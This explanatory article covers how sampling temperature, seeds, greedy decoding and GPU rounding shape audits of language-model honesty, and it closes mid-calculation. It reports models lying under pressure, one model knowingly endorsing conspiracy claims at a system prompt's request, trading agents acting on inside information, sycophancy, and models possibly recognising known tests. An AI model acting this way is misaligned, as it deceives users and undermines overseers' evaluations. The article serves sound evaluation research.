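# Does sampling randomness matter when auditing whether a language model is honest?

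## How a model's answer is drawn and how an audit scores it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It builds an answer one small piece at a time and, in ordinary use, makes a random choice at each step, so the same question can get a true answer on one run and a false one on the next. Developers and outside researchers try to find out whether a model is honest by auditing it. They give the model a planned set of questions or scenarios, collect one or more complete answers to each (each answer is called a draw), and classify the answers. The result is usually the percentage of cases in which the model lied.

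Chance affects that percentage, and so does the person or program that classifies the answers. When auditors report that a model lied, they may have found a settled disposition to deceive, an unlucky draw, or a grader's mistake. They can't tell which from the percentage alone.

A model is honest if it says what it believes and accurate if what it believes is true, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is honest but inaccurate. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scored honesty and accuracy separately. It took a model's belief to be, roughly, the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions, and defined a lie as a statement that differs from that belief and that the speaker means the listener to accept as true. The more accurate of two models could also lie more often. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, held the correct belief on 33.6% of the test items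 and lied on 21.5%, while Grok 2, a much larger model from xAI, held the correct belief on 72.5% and lied on 63.0%.

### From prompt to answer

A model's answer starts from the prompt, which often contains more than the user typed. Companies put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question, and these can change without notice. *Dating the Model* (2026) traces some of the variation in test results to the current date, which appears in system prompts that the tester can't see.

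Software then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and for every one of them it computes a raw score for how well that token would continue the text so far. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, give it in the standard form:

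p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is the probability that token i comes next, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The operator sets the temperature, T. A low temperature widens the gaps between logits, so the most likely token gets nearly all the probability. A high temperature narrows the gaps, so less likely tokens get a larger share.

Suppose a model is partway through an answer and has only two possible continuations, one leading to a truthful statement and the other to a false one. If the truthful continuation's logit is higher by 1, the formula gives the false continuation a probability of 1/(1 + exp(1/T)).

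| Setting | Truthful continuation | False continuation |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 62% | 38% |
| T = 1 | 73% | 27% |
| T = 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is also called temperature zero, although software handles it as a separate case because the formula would require dividing by zero. The model's logits are identical in all four rows of the table. An auditor who used only greedy decoding would see the truthful answer every time and miss the false answer that users get 27% of the time at T = 1. If the false answer were more probable, the same auditor would see it every time and could easily mistake it for a fixed habit.

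The random choice comes from an algorithm that produces numbers that look random, and a starting number called the seed determines the whole series. The probabilities can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At T = 1, the truthful continuation covers the stretch from 0 to 0.73 and the false one covers the rest, so if the algorithm produces 0.80, the false continuation is chosen. At T = 0.5, the boundary moves to 0.88, and the same 0.80 now selects the truthful one. With the same seed, settings and logits, the answer is the same every time, but it may not be typical of the answers the model gives at those settings.

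Greedy decoding avoids sampling randomness, but it can produce poor text in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the early model GPT-2 Large continue passages from the web. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the text fell into repetitive loops. When they sampled from the full set of probabilities, it became incoherent. They attributed the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often. They proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities and draws from that set.

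Top-p can matter to an auditor as much as temperature does. In the example at T = 1, p = 0.9 keeps both continuations, and the false one stays at 27%. At the same temperature with p = 0.7, the truthful continuation passes the threshold by itself, so the false one can never appear.

After choosing a token, the software adds it to the text and repeats the process. A short reply takes a few dozen such steps. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, take thousands, and so do agents, which are models that use tools in a loop and act on the results. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent, where a few different tokens determine whether it looks up an order or escalates the complaint. The two actions return different information, and everything that follows depends on it.

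Small chances add up over such a run. If one choice in a thousand, on average, would change the course of a run, about 86% of runs with 2,000 choices contain at least one such change. Most of these changes affect only phrasing. But a model that writes, early in its reasoning, that the client doesn't need to hear about the defect will go on to write an answer consistent with that.

Nobody can read the probability of a lie off a single pair of logits, because many different sentences express the same falsehood. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible twenty-token sequences. Auditors can't sort that many into lies and truths and add up their probabilities, so they have to estimate the probability of a lie from sampled answers.

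### From answer to reported rate

A judge, more often another language model than a person, reads each answer and labels it. Turning answers into a percentage can take several steps, as in the procedure of Ren and colleagues. Each of their items has a proposition with a checkable value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt sets up a situation, such as a press officer's job, in which a false statement would serve some purpose. After the model answers, the researchers ask the question neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions as a further check.

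The judge only identifies which value of the proposition each answer commits to, and an ordinary program compares the values, because Ren and colleagues found direct comparison by a judge unreliable. The pressured statement can match the belief, contradict it, or evade the question. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, the item is recorded as "no belief". Only a contradiction counts as a lie. The scenarios supply the intent to mislead, and the audit doesn't check for it in each draw. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their lying verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

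The honesty score is one minus the lie rate, so it counts every item on which the model didn't lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, lied on 26.6% of items and therefore scored 73.4%, but it plainly told the truth on only 47.6%. The remaining 25.8% were evasions and items without a consistent belief.

The measured lie rate also depends on how many answers are drawn per prompt. Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the item as a lie if any of the ten answers was one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o's rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, with no change to the models or the prompts. If every prompt had the same 26.6% chance of producing a lie from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten independent draws would have produced at least one lie on about 95% of the prompts. The much smaller rise suggests that some prompts produced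 a lie nearly every time and many others hardly ever did.

Laboratories now report such figures at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an honesty rate on the same benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval. The rate is the share of 904 prompts on which the model did not contradict its own stated belief under pressure. A separate test covers factual accuracy. Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic traced the drop to system prompts that steer the model towards conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claim as false and judged the request to be low in harm, then complied. This reasoning is better evidence of a lie than the contradiction alone, because drawing a wrong token by chance would not explain why the model had already identified the claim as false.

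Contradiction alone can be very misleading when the answers are unstable. If the two continuations again have probabilities of 73% and 27%, and pressure has no effect, one neutral draw and one pressured draw will still disagree 39% of the time. Requiring three matching neutral answers excludes most of these items as "no belief", but about 12% of the total would still count as lies.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from models with downloadable weights by asking a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure and checking whether the answers conflicted. Some of their settings tested sycophancy, in which a model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed the model's answer at random, towards the user's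 view or away from it. They first labelled every change towards the user's view as sycophantic. When a second model, GPT-5, reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed. The researchers describe even their best labels as hard to trust. Counting the changes away from the user's view would give at least a rough measure of how much of the effect was noise.

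### Where the variation comes from

Two runs of the same audit can differ for five reasons.

- The software chooses tokens at random from the model's probabilities, so two draws from one prompt can part ways at any token (decoding randomness).
- Rounding in the arithmetic can shift the logits slightly from run to run, which is enough to change an answer even under greedy decoding (numerical nondeterminism).
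- A change of wording, spacing or hidden instructions gives the model a different input, even where a human reader would see the same question.
- The judge may label the same answer differently on a second reading, and another judge may apply another standard.
- The model may have no settled belief on the point, in which case its statement has nothing to contradict.

The size of each source of variation depends on the task, and much of the measurement comes from outside honesty testing. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.56% of the variance in originality to repeated draws from one model and 36.43% to the choice of prompt. For fluency the order reverses, with 33.70% from repeated draws and 4.22% from prompts. Neither split can safely be applied to lying, but the reversal shows that an auditor cannot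 assume in advance which source is larger.

The evidence is clearer for judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, the spread between three judge models was two to four times the spread of a single judge over ten runs. Rerunning one judge would therefore miss most of the disagreement. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent wordings on ten questions, with twenty trials each, and the majority verdict changed for several questions.

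Changing the seed can have little effect on an audit's averages, because averaging over many prompts cancels much of the randomness in single answers. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports results for two small open-weight models under three seeds each. The average ratios of outcomes between demographic groups were all close to 1, with standard deviations of only 0.002 and 0.015. OpenAI's interface offers no seed setting for GPT-5.2, so the researchers sent each prompt in a subsample five times, 18,000 calls in all, and measured the variation directly.

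## Randomness in choosing words: temperature, seeds and greedy decoding

An auditor can avoid lucky and unlucky draws by using greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. It needs only one answer per prompt, and anyone who repeats the test should get nearly the same result. Some researchers also treat the greedy answer as the model's real answer and sampled answers as noisy versions of it. For example, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) aims to keep a model's refusals stable at high temperatures, and uses the model's greedy response as the standard for when it should refuse.

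For an honesty audit, this treatment relies on three premises:

- The most probable token reflects the model's view.
- A series of most probable tokens makes up the most probable answer.
- Users receive that answer.

Each is true in some cases, but none is true in general.

### Does the greedy answer represent the model?

A token's probability depends on wording as well as content. Suppose a user asks a model whether a product failed a safety test. An admission could begin with "Yes", "Unfortunately", "It" or "The", while a denial nearly always begins with "No". Because the probability of an admission is split among four words, "No" can be the most likely first word, and greedy decoding will pick it, even if the model would usually admit the failure. Restricting the whole reply to "Yes" or "No" mostly removes this problem, because the greedy answer is then the one that sampling would produce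 more often. However, greedy decoding still gives the same result whether the probability of "No" is 51% or 99%.

Reasoning models add a further difficulty because the most probable first token of the answer can change with the reasoning that comes before it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, always reasons before it answers, and users can't switch the reasoning off, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

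In an example from outside honesty testing, *Scrouting* (2026) trained a search agent to find the files in a code repository that matter for a given task, and tested it on 450 tasks. The agent reported a result 21.3% of the time under greedy decoding and 71.8% of the time with a single draw at a temperature of 0.9. The average report was somewhat less complete at the higher temperature (recall fell from 0.517 to 0.426), but the rate of finding the right files still rose from 11.0% to 30.6%. Someone who relied on the greedy output would have concluded that the agent usually had nothing to report. In an honesty audit, the same mistake could make a model look more honest than it is, because a model that gives no answer hasn't lied.

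The second premise fails because greedy decoding picks each word without considering what could follow it. Suppose the most likely opening word has probability 0.4 and leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that begins with it has probability 0.04. Another opening word has probability 0.3 and leads to one particular continuation 90% of the time, so that complete answer has probability 0.27. Greedy decoding picks the opening word with probability 0.4 and misses the more likely answer. A more thorough search could find it, but Holtzman and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 showed that such searches tend to produce repetitive loops, which can't reasonably be read as the model's opinion.

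Users rarely receive the greedy answer word for word. If each token in a 50-token answer had a 90% chance of selection, the complete text would appear in about one draw in 200. This wouldn't matter if the other 199 draws made the same claim in different words, but an auditor who looks only at the greedy answer can't tell whether they do. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) presents a prompt for which the greedy completion was safe but several sampled completions were harmful, and argues that an evaluator using greedy decoding alone would have certified the prompt as safe.

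The third premise does hold for some operators. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can choose greedy decoding for its customers, and an audit that also uses greedy decoding then tests the outputs those customers get.

### A worked example

Suppose the model in the failed safety test example knows about the failure. It starts its answer with "No" with probability 0.4, "Yes" with probability 0.3 and "Unfortunately" with probability 0.3. "No" always leads to a denial, which is a lie, and the other two always lead to an admission. Greedy decoding always picks "No", so the model lies every time. With sampling at T = 1, the model lies 40% of the time and tells most users the truth.

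If the outcomes are reversed, the word with probability 0.4 leads to the truth, and each of the two words with probability 0.3 leads to a lie. The model then never lies under greedy decoding, but it lies to 60% of users at T = 1.

In the softmax formula, changing the temperature from 1 to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, so 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09 before rescaling. The most likely word then has a probability of 0.16/0.34, or 47%.

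| Setting | Lie rate if the likeliest word leads to the lie | Lie rate if the other two words lead to the lie |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 37% | 63% |
| T = 1 | 40% | 60% |
| T = 0.5 | 47% | 53% |
| T = 0.2 | 68% | 32% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Raising the temperature lowers the lie rate in one column and raises it in the other. The effect depends on whether the lie or the truth begins with the most likely word, so a higher temperature does not consistently make a model more or less honest.

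Fixing the seed at T = 1 doesn't solve the problem. Depending on the seed, the auditor gets the same lie or the same truthful answer every time, and neither result reveals the 40%.

One large advantage of sampling is that its errors shrink as the audit grows. With 1,000 different prompts that all behave like the first version of the example, one draw from each gives a lie rate of about 40%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Greedy decoding gives 100% however many prompts the auditor adds. If half the prompts behaved like the first version and half like the second, both methods would give an average of 50%, but greedy decoding would do so only because its 60-point errors on every prompt cancelled out.

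### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often models' refusal of harmful requests changes between draws. The study tested four small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five seeds per temperature, which produced 70,080 answers in all. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label over the 20 draws.

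At any one temperature, with only the seed changing, the share of prompts with more than one label was as follows.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% |

The seed should make no difference at T = 0, so the changes in that row come from rounding in the computation and from the judge. Most of the increase with temperature happens at low temperatures, and for Qwen 3 8B there is hardly any above T = 0.3.

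These flip rates rise with the number of draws, as do the lie rates that Ren and colleagues measured over ten draws, so comparing them with other studies requires care. An answer with a 1% chance per draw appears in about 5% of five-draw tests and 18% of 20-draw tests.

The flips are also a poor guide to averages. Full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0% of answers, even though labels were least stable there. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to help with the request. Much of the instability came from requests that Larsen's keyword search classed as involving copyright. Of these 112 requests, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 draws agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. The models' answers seem to have varied most when it was unclear whether the request was harmful.

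Larsen also measured how often a single draw matches the majority label of five seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. Larsen concludes from this that one sample is enough under greedy decoding (temperature 0).

A single greedy answer is enough to predict other greedy answers. The 98.7% agreement doesn't measure what the model does at T = 1, because the draw and the majority label it is compared with come from the same temperature. In the worked example, a greedy draw would agree with the greedy majority 100% of the time whether the lie rate at T = 1 is 40% or 60%. An auditor would need to compare the greedy label with the majority label at the temperature users get.

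The figures are also somewhat inflated, because the single draw is one of the five that vote on the reference label. If a model chose between two labels at random with equal probability, a single draw would still match the majority of its own group of five about 69% of the time. The 90.3% at T = 1 therefore overstates how well one draw would predict the majority of a fresh set.

Whether a model refuses is also a separate question from whether it is honest. A model doesn't lie by explaining correctly how to pick a lock, or by declining to explain, since declining makes no claim about locks. Ren and colleagues' benchmark would count a refusal as an evasion, not a lie. Only a narrower finding from Larsen's study carries over to honesty, which is that small models often make different decisions about the same prompt on different draws, and do so more often when the temperature is above zero.

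### An insider-trading scenario at eleven temperatures

The Aithos Research Foundation ran an experiment closer to the concerns of an honesty audit. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) used a published scenario in which a model acts as a trading agent and can trade illegally on inside information. They ran seven models at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 300 draws at each setting, and reported the share of draws in which the model broke the rules. This share measures misconduct rather than lying, because a model can make an illegal trade without stating anything false.

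DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of draws at T = 0 and 53.3% at T = 0.6, and the rate declined at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at T = 0 to about 30% at T = 0.7 and above, and more than half of the increase came before T = 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 24B's rate stayed between 59% and 76% and fell slightly as the temperature rose. The rates for Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B were at or near zero at every temperature.

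*Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier summary covering six models, reports a ten- to elevenfold increase for DeepSeek and Qwen. In the later figures, the increase is tenfold for DeepSeek and closer to eighteenfold for Qwen. Such multiples are imprecise when the starting rate is low. Qwen's starting rate of 1.7% is five violations in 300 draws, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.7% to 3.8% and therefore an eightfold to fortyfold increase. The increase itself isn't in doubt, since DeepSeek's 48-point rise is about 15 times its standard error.

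These results include cases like both columns of the worked example. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the most probable path usually led to acceptable behaviour, and random choices made other paths possible. For Mistral, the most probable path usually led to a violation, which random choices sometimes avoided. A single choice between words can't explain DeepSeek's decline above T = 0.6, but an agent makes many choices before it trades, and temperature can push the early and late ones in different directions.

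Libert and colleagues also repeated the 300-draw test six times at fixed temperatures and found the results varied by 3 to 10 percentage points from run to run. Lowering the temperature didn't reduce this variation. They call it a noise floor and say it contradicts the common assumption that tests at T = 0 are reproducible.

Ordinary sampling error could produce a spread of this size. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error of a rate measured from 300 independent draws is

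sqrt(0.3 × 0.7 / 300) = 0.026

or 2.6 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of six such measurements averages about 2.5 standard errors, which comes to 6.7 points. With a true rate of 5% the expected gap is about 3 points, and with 50% it is a little over 7. A gap of 10 points at a rate of 30% would turn up slightly less than one time in ten. If "3 to 10 points" means the distance between the highest and lowest runs, then, it gives no sign that the models behaved differently from one run to the next. It would be a sign of something else only if it were a standard deviation.

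Their conclusion about T = 0 is correct for a simpler reason. All 300 draws used the same prompt, so perfectly repeatable greedy decoding would have produced 300 identical answers and a rate of either 0% or 100%. DeepSeek's rate was 5.3%, so its answers were not all identical. When answers vary for any reason, rates measured from 300 of them will vary too.

All of these results come from one scenario, and rewording it changed the rates more than changing the temperature did. The models that never broke the rules at any temperature may have robust principles, or they may have learned in training to recognise a well-known test, as Libert and colleagues point out.

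### Why temperature made little difference elsewhere

Wu, Du and colleagues (*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, 2025) found that temperature had almost no effect on measures they designed to detect deception. They gave models a shuffled list of facts about who can contact whom, such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", and asked whether the first person in a chain could reach the last. Some chains had a missing link. After asking about a broken chain, they asked an easier question about a shorter stretch of it with the same gap. They counted it as deceptive behaviour if the model claimed that the long chain was complete but recognised the gap in the short one. A second score compared accuracy on complete and broken chains to check whether a model systematically tended to invent links or deny them.

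Wu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for OpenAI models, using chains of ten people, and both scores stayed largely the same. The scores may not measure deception, since a model might just find the longer chain harder, and they accept that the behaviour score alone can't rule this out. The stability still needs an explanation, given the results for DeepSeek and Qwen in the trading scenario.

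One reason is that Wu and colleagues asked for a single "Yes" or "No", so the temperature acts on only one choice. A trading agent writes hundreds of tokens, and any of them can change what it does next.

Averaging over many questions is probably just as important. On chains of ten people, o3-mini and o4-mini had behaviour scores of zero, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.27 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.62. Even a score of 0.62 can come from a model that is consistently right on some questions and consistently wrong on others, and temperature hardly affects such answers. When a model's answers to a question vary, a lower temperature makes a 30% chance of error smaller and a 70% chance larger, so the changes partly cancel over a large set of questions. Temperature could therefore have changed individual answers in Wu and colleagues' test without moving the average. The Aithos experiment had only one prompt, so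 this cancelling could not happen.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an older comparison on tests of ability, fits the same pattern. It compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling at T = 1, mostly on small open-weight models that are now well out of date. Scores differed little on tests with short or multiple-choice answers but a great deal on programming. On MixEval, which calls for short answers, Llama 3 8B scored 74.6 with greedy decoding and 72.5 with sampling. On HumanEval, which requires writing code, it scored 58.5 with greedy decoding and 31.8 with sampling. Greedy decoding usually produced the better score, which is a good reason to use it when measuring what a model can do, but not when measuring how often the model lies to people who get sampled answers.

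Song and colleagues also checked whether the decoding method changed the models' ranking. The two rankings mostly agreed, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) between 0.71 and 0.92. One exception was on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, where Qwen2 7B led Llama 3 8B by 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding but trailed it by 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling.

Temperature can change how often models break the rules without changing their ranking. In the trading scenario, Mistral broke the rules most often at T = 0, followed by DeepSeek, Qwen and the models near zero. The order was the same at T = 0.6, although DeepSeek's rate was ten times higher. Someone choosing the best-behaved model would have made the same choice at either temperature, but a regulator who required a violation rate below 10% would have passed DeepSeek at T = 0 and failed it at T = 0.6.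 Wu and colleagues also report stable rankings, but across follow-up questions of different lengths, not across temperatures.

### Which temperatures auditors use

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models admit in their written reasoning that a hint in the prompt changed their answer. Young set the temperature to 0 and the seed to 103 "for reproducibility", though the seed has no effect because decoding at temperature 0 is greedy. Greedy decoding suits this test, which compares answers with and without the hint, because random token choice can't explain a changed answer. Hopkins and colleagues, by contrast, had to deal with hints that changed answers at random. The drawback of greedy decoding is that each question yields only one line of reasoning per condition, and a model that admits to using the hint there might not admit it at temperature 1.

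Greedy decoding also helps when comparing two versions of the same software. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examines a technique for speeding up models, in which a small model drafts tokens and the main model checks them. If the fast and slow versions produce identical text, the technique can't have affected safety on those prompts, and nobody has to judge the answers. The paper reports no detectable difference in safety and explicitly limits this finding to temperature zero.

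Wu and colleagues used T = 1 for all their main experiments because temperature had made little difference in their tests and some of the OpenAI models accepted no other value. Libert and colleagues chose T = 0.7 for their main study of moral decisions, to imitate realistic use and because most of their models showed some variation around that temperature. Henselmans and Prinzhorn had recommended testing across the full range of temperatures at which companies might deploy a model. That makes sense for open-weight models, whose operators can choose any setting.

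Many leading commercial models no longer let users choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default, and that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, includes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only 1. A user-compiled table in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is off. Outside auditors therefore can't test many of these models with greedy decoding, but an audit that samples at the default settings at least matches what most users of the interface get.

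A reported temperature can also be wrong without the auditor knowing. Many researchers reach commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different companies. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the temperature setting "will be ignored", whereas Anthropic's own interface returns an error. OpenRouter gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher who asks for temperature 0 therefore gets ordinary sampled answers with no warning, and may publish a single random draw per prompt as the model's greedy answer. Researchers can easily check for this by sending one open-ended prompt several times, because long answers sampled at a temperature of 1 usually diverge within the first sentence or two.

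## Why answers still differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes chance from the choice of tokens, yet the same prompt can still get different answers on different runs. In Larsen's refusal tests, labels changed on 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature zero. Apart from mistakes by the judge, the usual cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a long sum depends slightly on the order in which the software adds the terms. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other people are using it.

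### How rounding changes a sum

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it first gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

In exact arithmetic, addition is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). Computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and floating-point addition is not associative.

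Language models mostly run in 16-bit number formats, which save memory and time. BF16, a common one, stores 7 binary digits after the leading one, which gives between two and three decimal digits of precision. FP16 stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how this affects the gap between the two highest logits of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, when it processes the same text under different conditions. The smallest nonzero change was 0.0625 in BF16, 0.0078 in FP16 and about 0.000001 in FP32. In both 16-bit formats, about half of the gaps did not change at all, because the error was too small to reach the next number the format can store.

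### Why the order depends on other users

A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that work at the same time. To keep them busy, a server processes requests from several users together as a batch. Each core can compute whole sums by itself if the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores. For example, it might divide 100 terms into five groups of 20 and then add the five subtotals. This changes the order of addition, which may change the rounding.

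Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published this explanation in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The load on the server determines the batch size, which determines how the software splits the sums. The company calls this a lack of batch invariance. Users cannot see or control the batch size, so the variation looks random to them.

A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return exactly the same answers. Many researchers had blamed differing answers on the GPU's parallel threads, reasoning that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the software adds each result as it arrives. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the order of addition as depending on thread scheduling. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage and disagrees with it. Adding results in order of arrival requires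 an operation called an atomic add, and the computation that generates text typically contains none. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit, even though the calculation involved both rounding and many cores.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's control runs support this. They processed each text twice on its own, then once in a batch of 32. The model's top-ranked token never changed between the two solo runs, but batching changed it at 62 of 32,640 positions. If thread timing were responsible, the solo runs should have differed too.

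An auditor checking for this problem can easily miss it. In BF16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no change in the logit gaps for 512-token texts at any batch size they tried. For 384-token texts, about 54% of the gaps changed at batch sizes of 8 and 16, and none changed at 32. The software happened to use the same order of addition in some of these cases. Identical answers to one repeated prompt therefore don't show that longer or shorter prompts will also get repeatable answers.

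### From a near-tie to a different answer

Most rounding differences don't affect greedy decoding, because the top token leads by a wide margin. In FP16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the top token changed at 62 (4.4%) of the 1,405 positions where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart, and at none of the other 31,235. When they compared formats on a single type of GPU, they counted 320 changes in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

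Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a change. In one run, their model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have". The gap between the two logits had shrunk from about 0.125 to almost nothing, and greedy decoding picked "have" instead of "know". Each run then continued from the word it had picked, so the two runs now had different inputs, and their logits could differ by far more than a rounding error.

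Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect by sending Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels (a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU), all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence for the company's explanation, because the model, the prompt and the decoding method stayed the same.

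An honesty auditor can't assume that the 80 texts give 80 different accounts of Feynman's life. The first split, between Queens and New York City, changed the wording but left the claim true, because Queens is part of New York City. The company counted distinct texts but didn't check how many contradicted one another.

### Where the probabilities move most

Rounding also affects sampled answers, because it changes the probabilities from which the software draws. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, repeating each test 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. Among the ten likeliest tokens at each step, only about 1% had probabilities that varied by 5 percentage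 points or more. The pattern was similar across models and processors.

The softmax formula explains why. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the same change in a logit has different effects on the probability. With two possible tokens, a small change d in the gap between their logits changes a probability p by about

p × (1 − p) × d

For d = 0.125, the change is 3.1 percentage points at p = 0.5 and only 0.1 points at p = 0.99. In the earlier example, where a model gives a false continuation 27% of the time, the same d would raise or lower that figure by about 2.5 points.

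Fu and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how susceptible an answer is to this variation. An auditor with access to those probabilities could look for places where the top two tokens were almost equally likely, and rerun only the answers that contain them. But many of these close calls will be like the one between "know" and "have", where either word could lead to the same claim.

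The studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues saw more variation with larger batches, Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical size of the change was nearly constant across batch sizes. An auditor therefore can't count on any particular batch size to reduce the variation.

### How far scores move

Yuan and colleagues tested whether these differences change benchmark scores. They ran four models under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table below gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for runs with greedy decoding. AIME'24 is the 2024 edition of an American high-school mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

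| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models and write much longer answers than the other two, so rounding has more chances to change a token.

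The 9.15 looks alarming, but AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. If a model had an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its score would have a standard deviation of

sqrt(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

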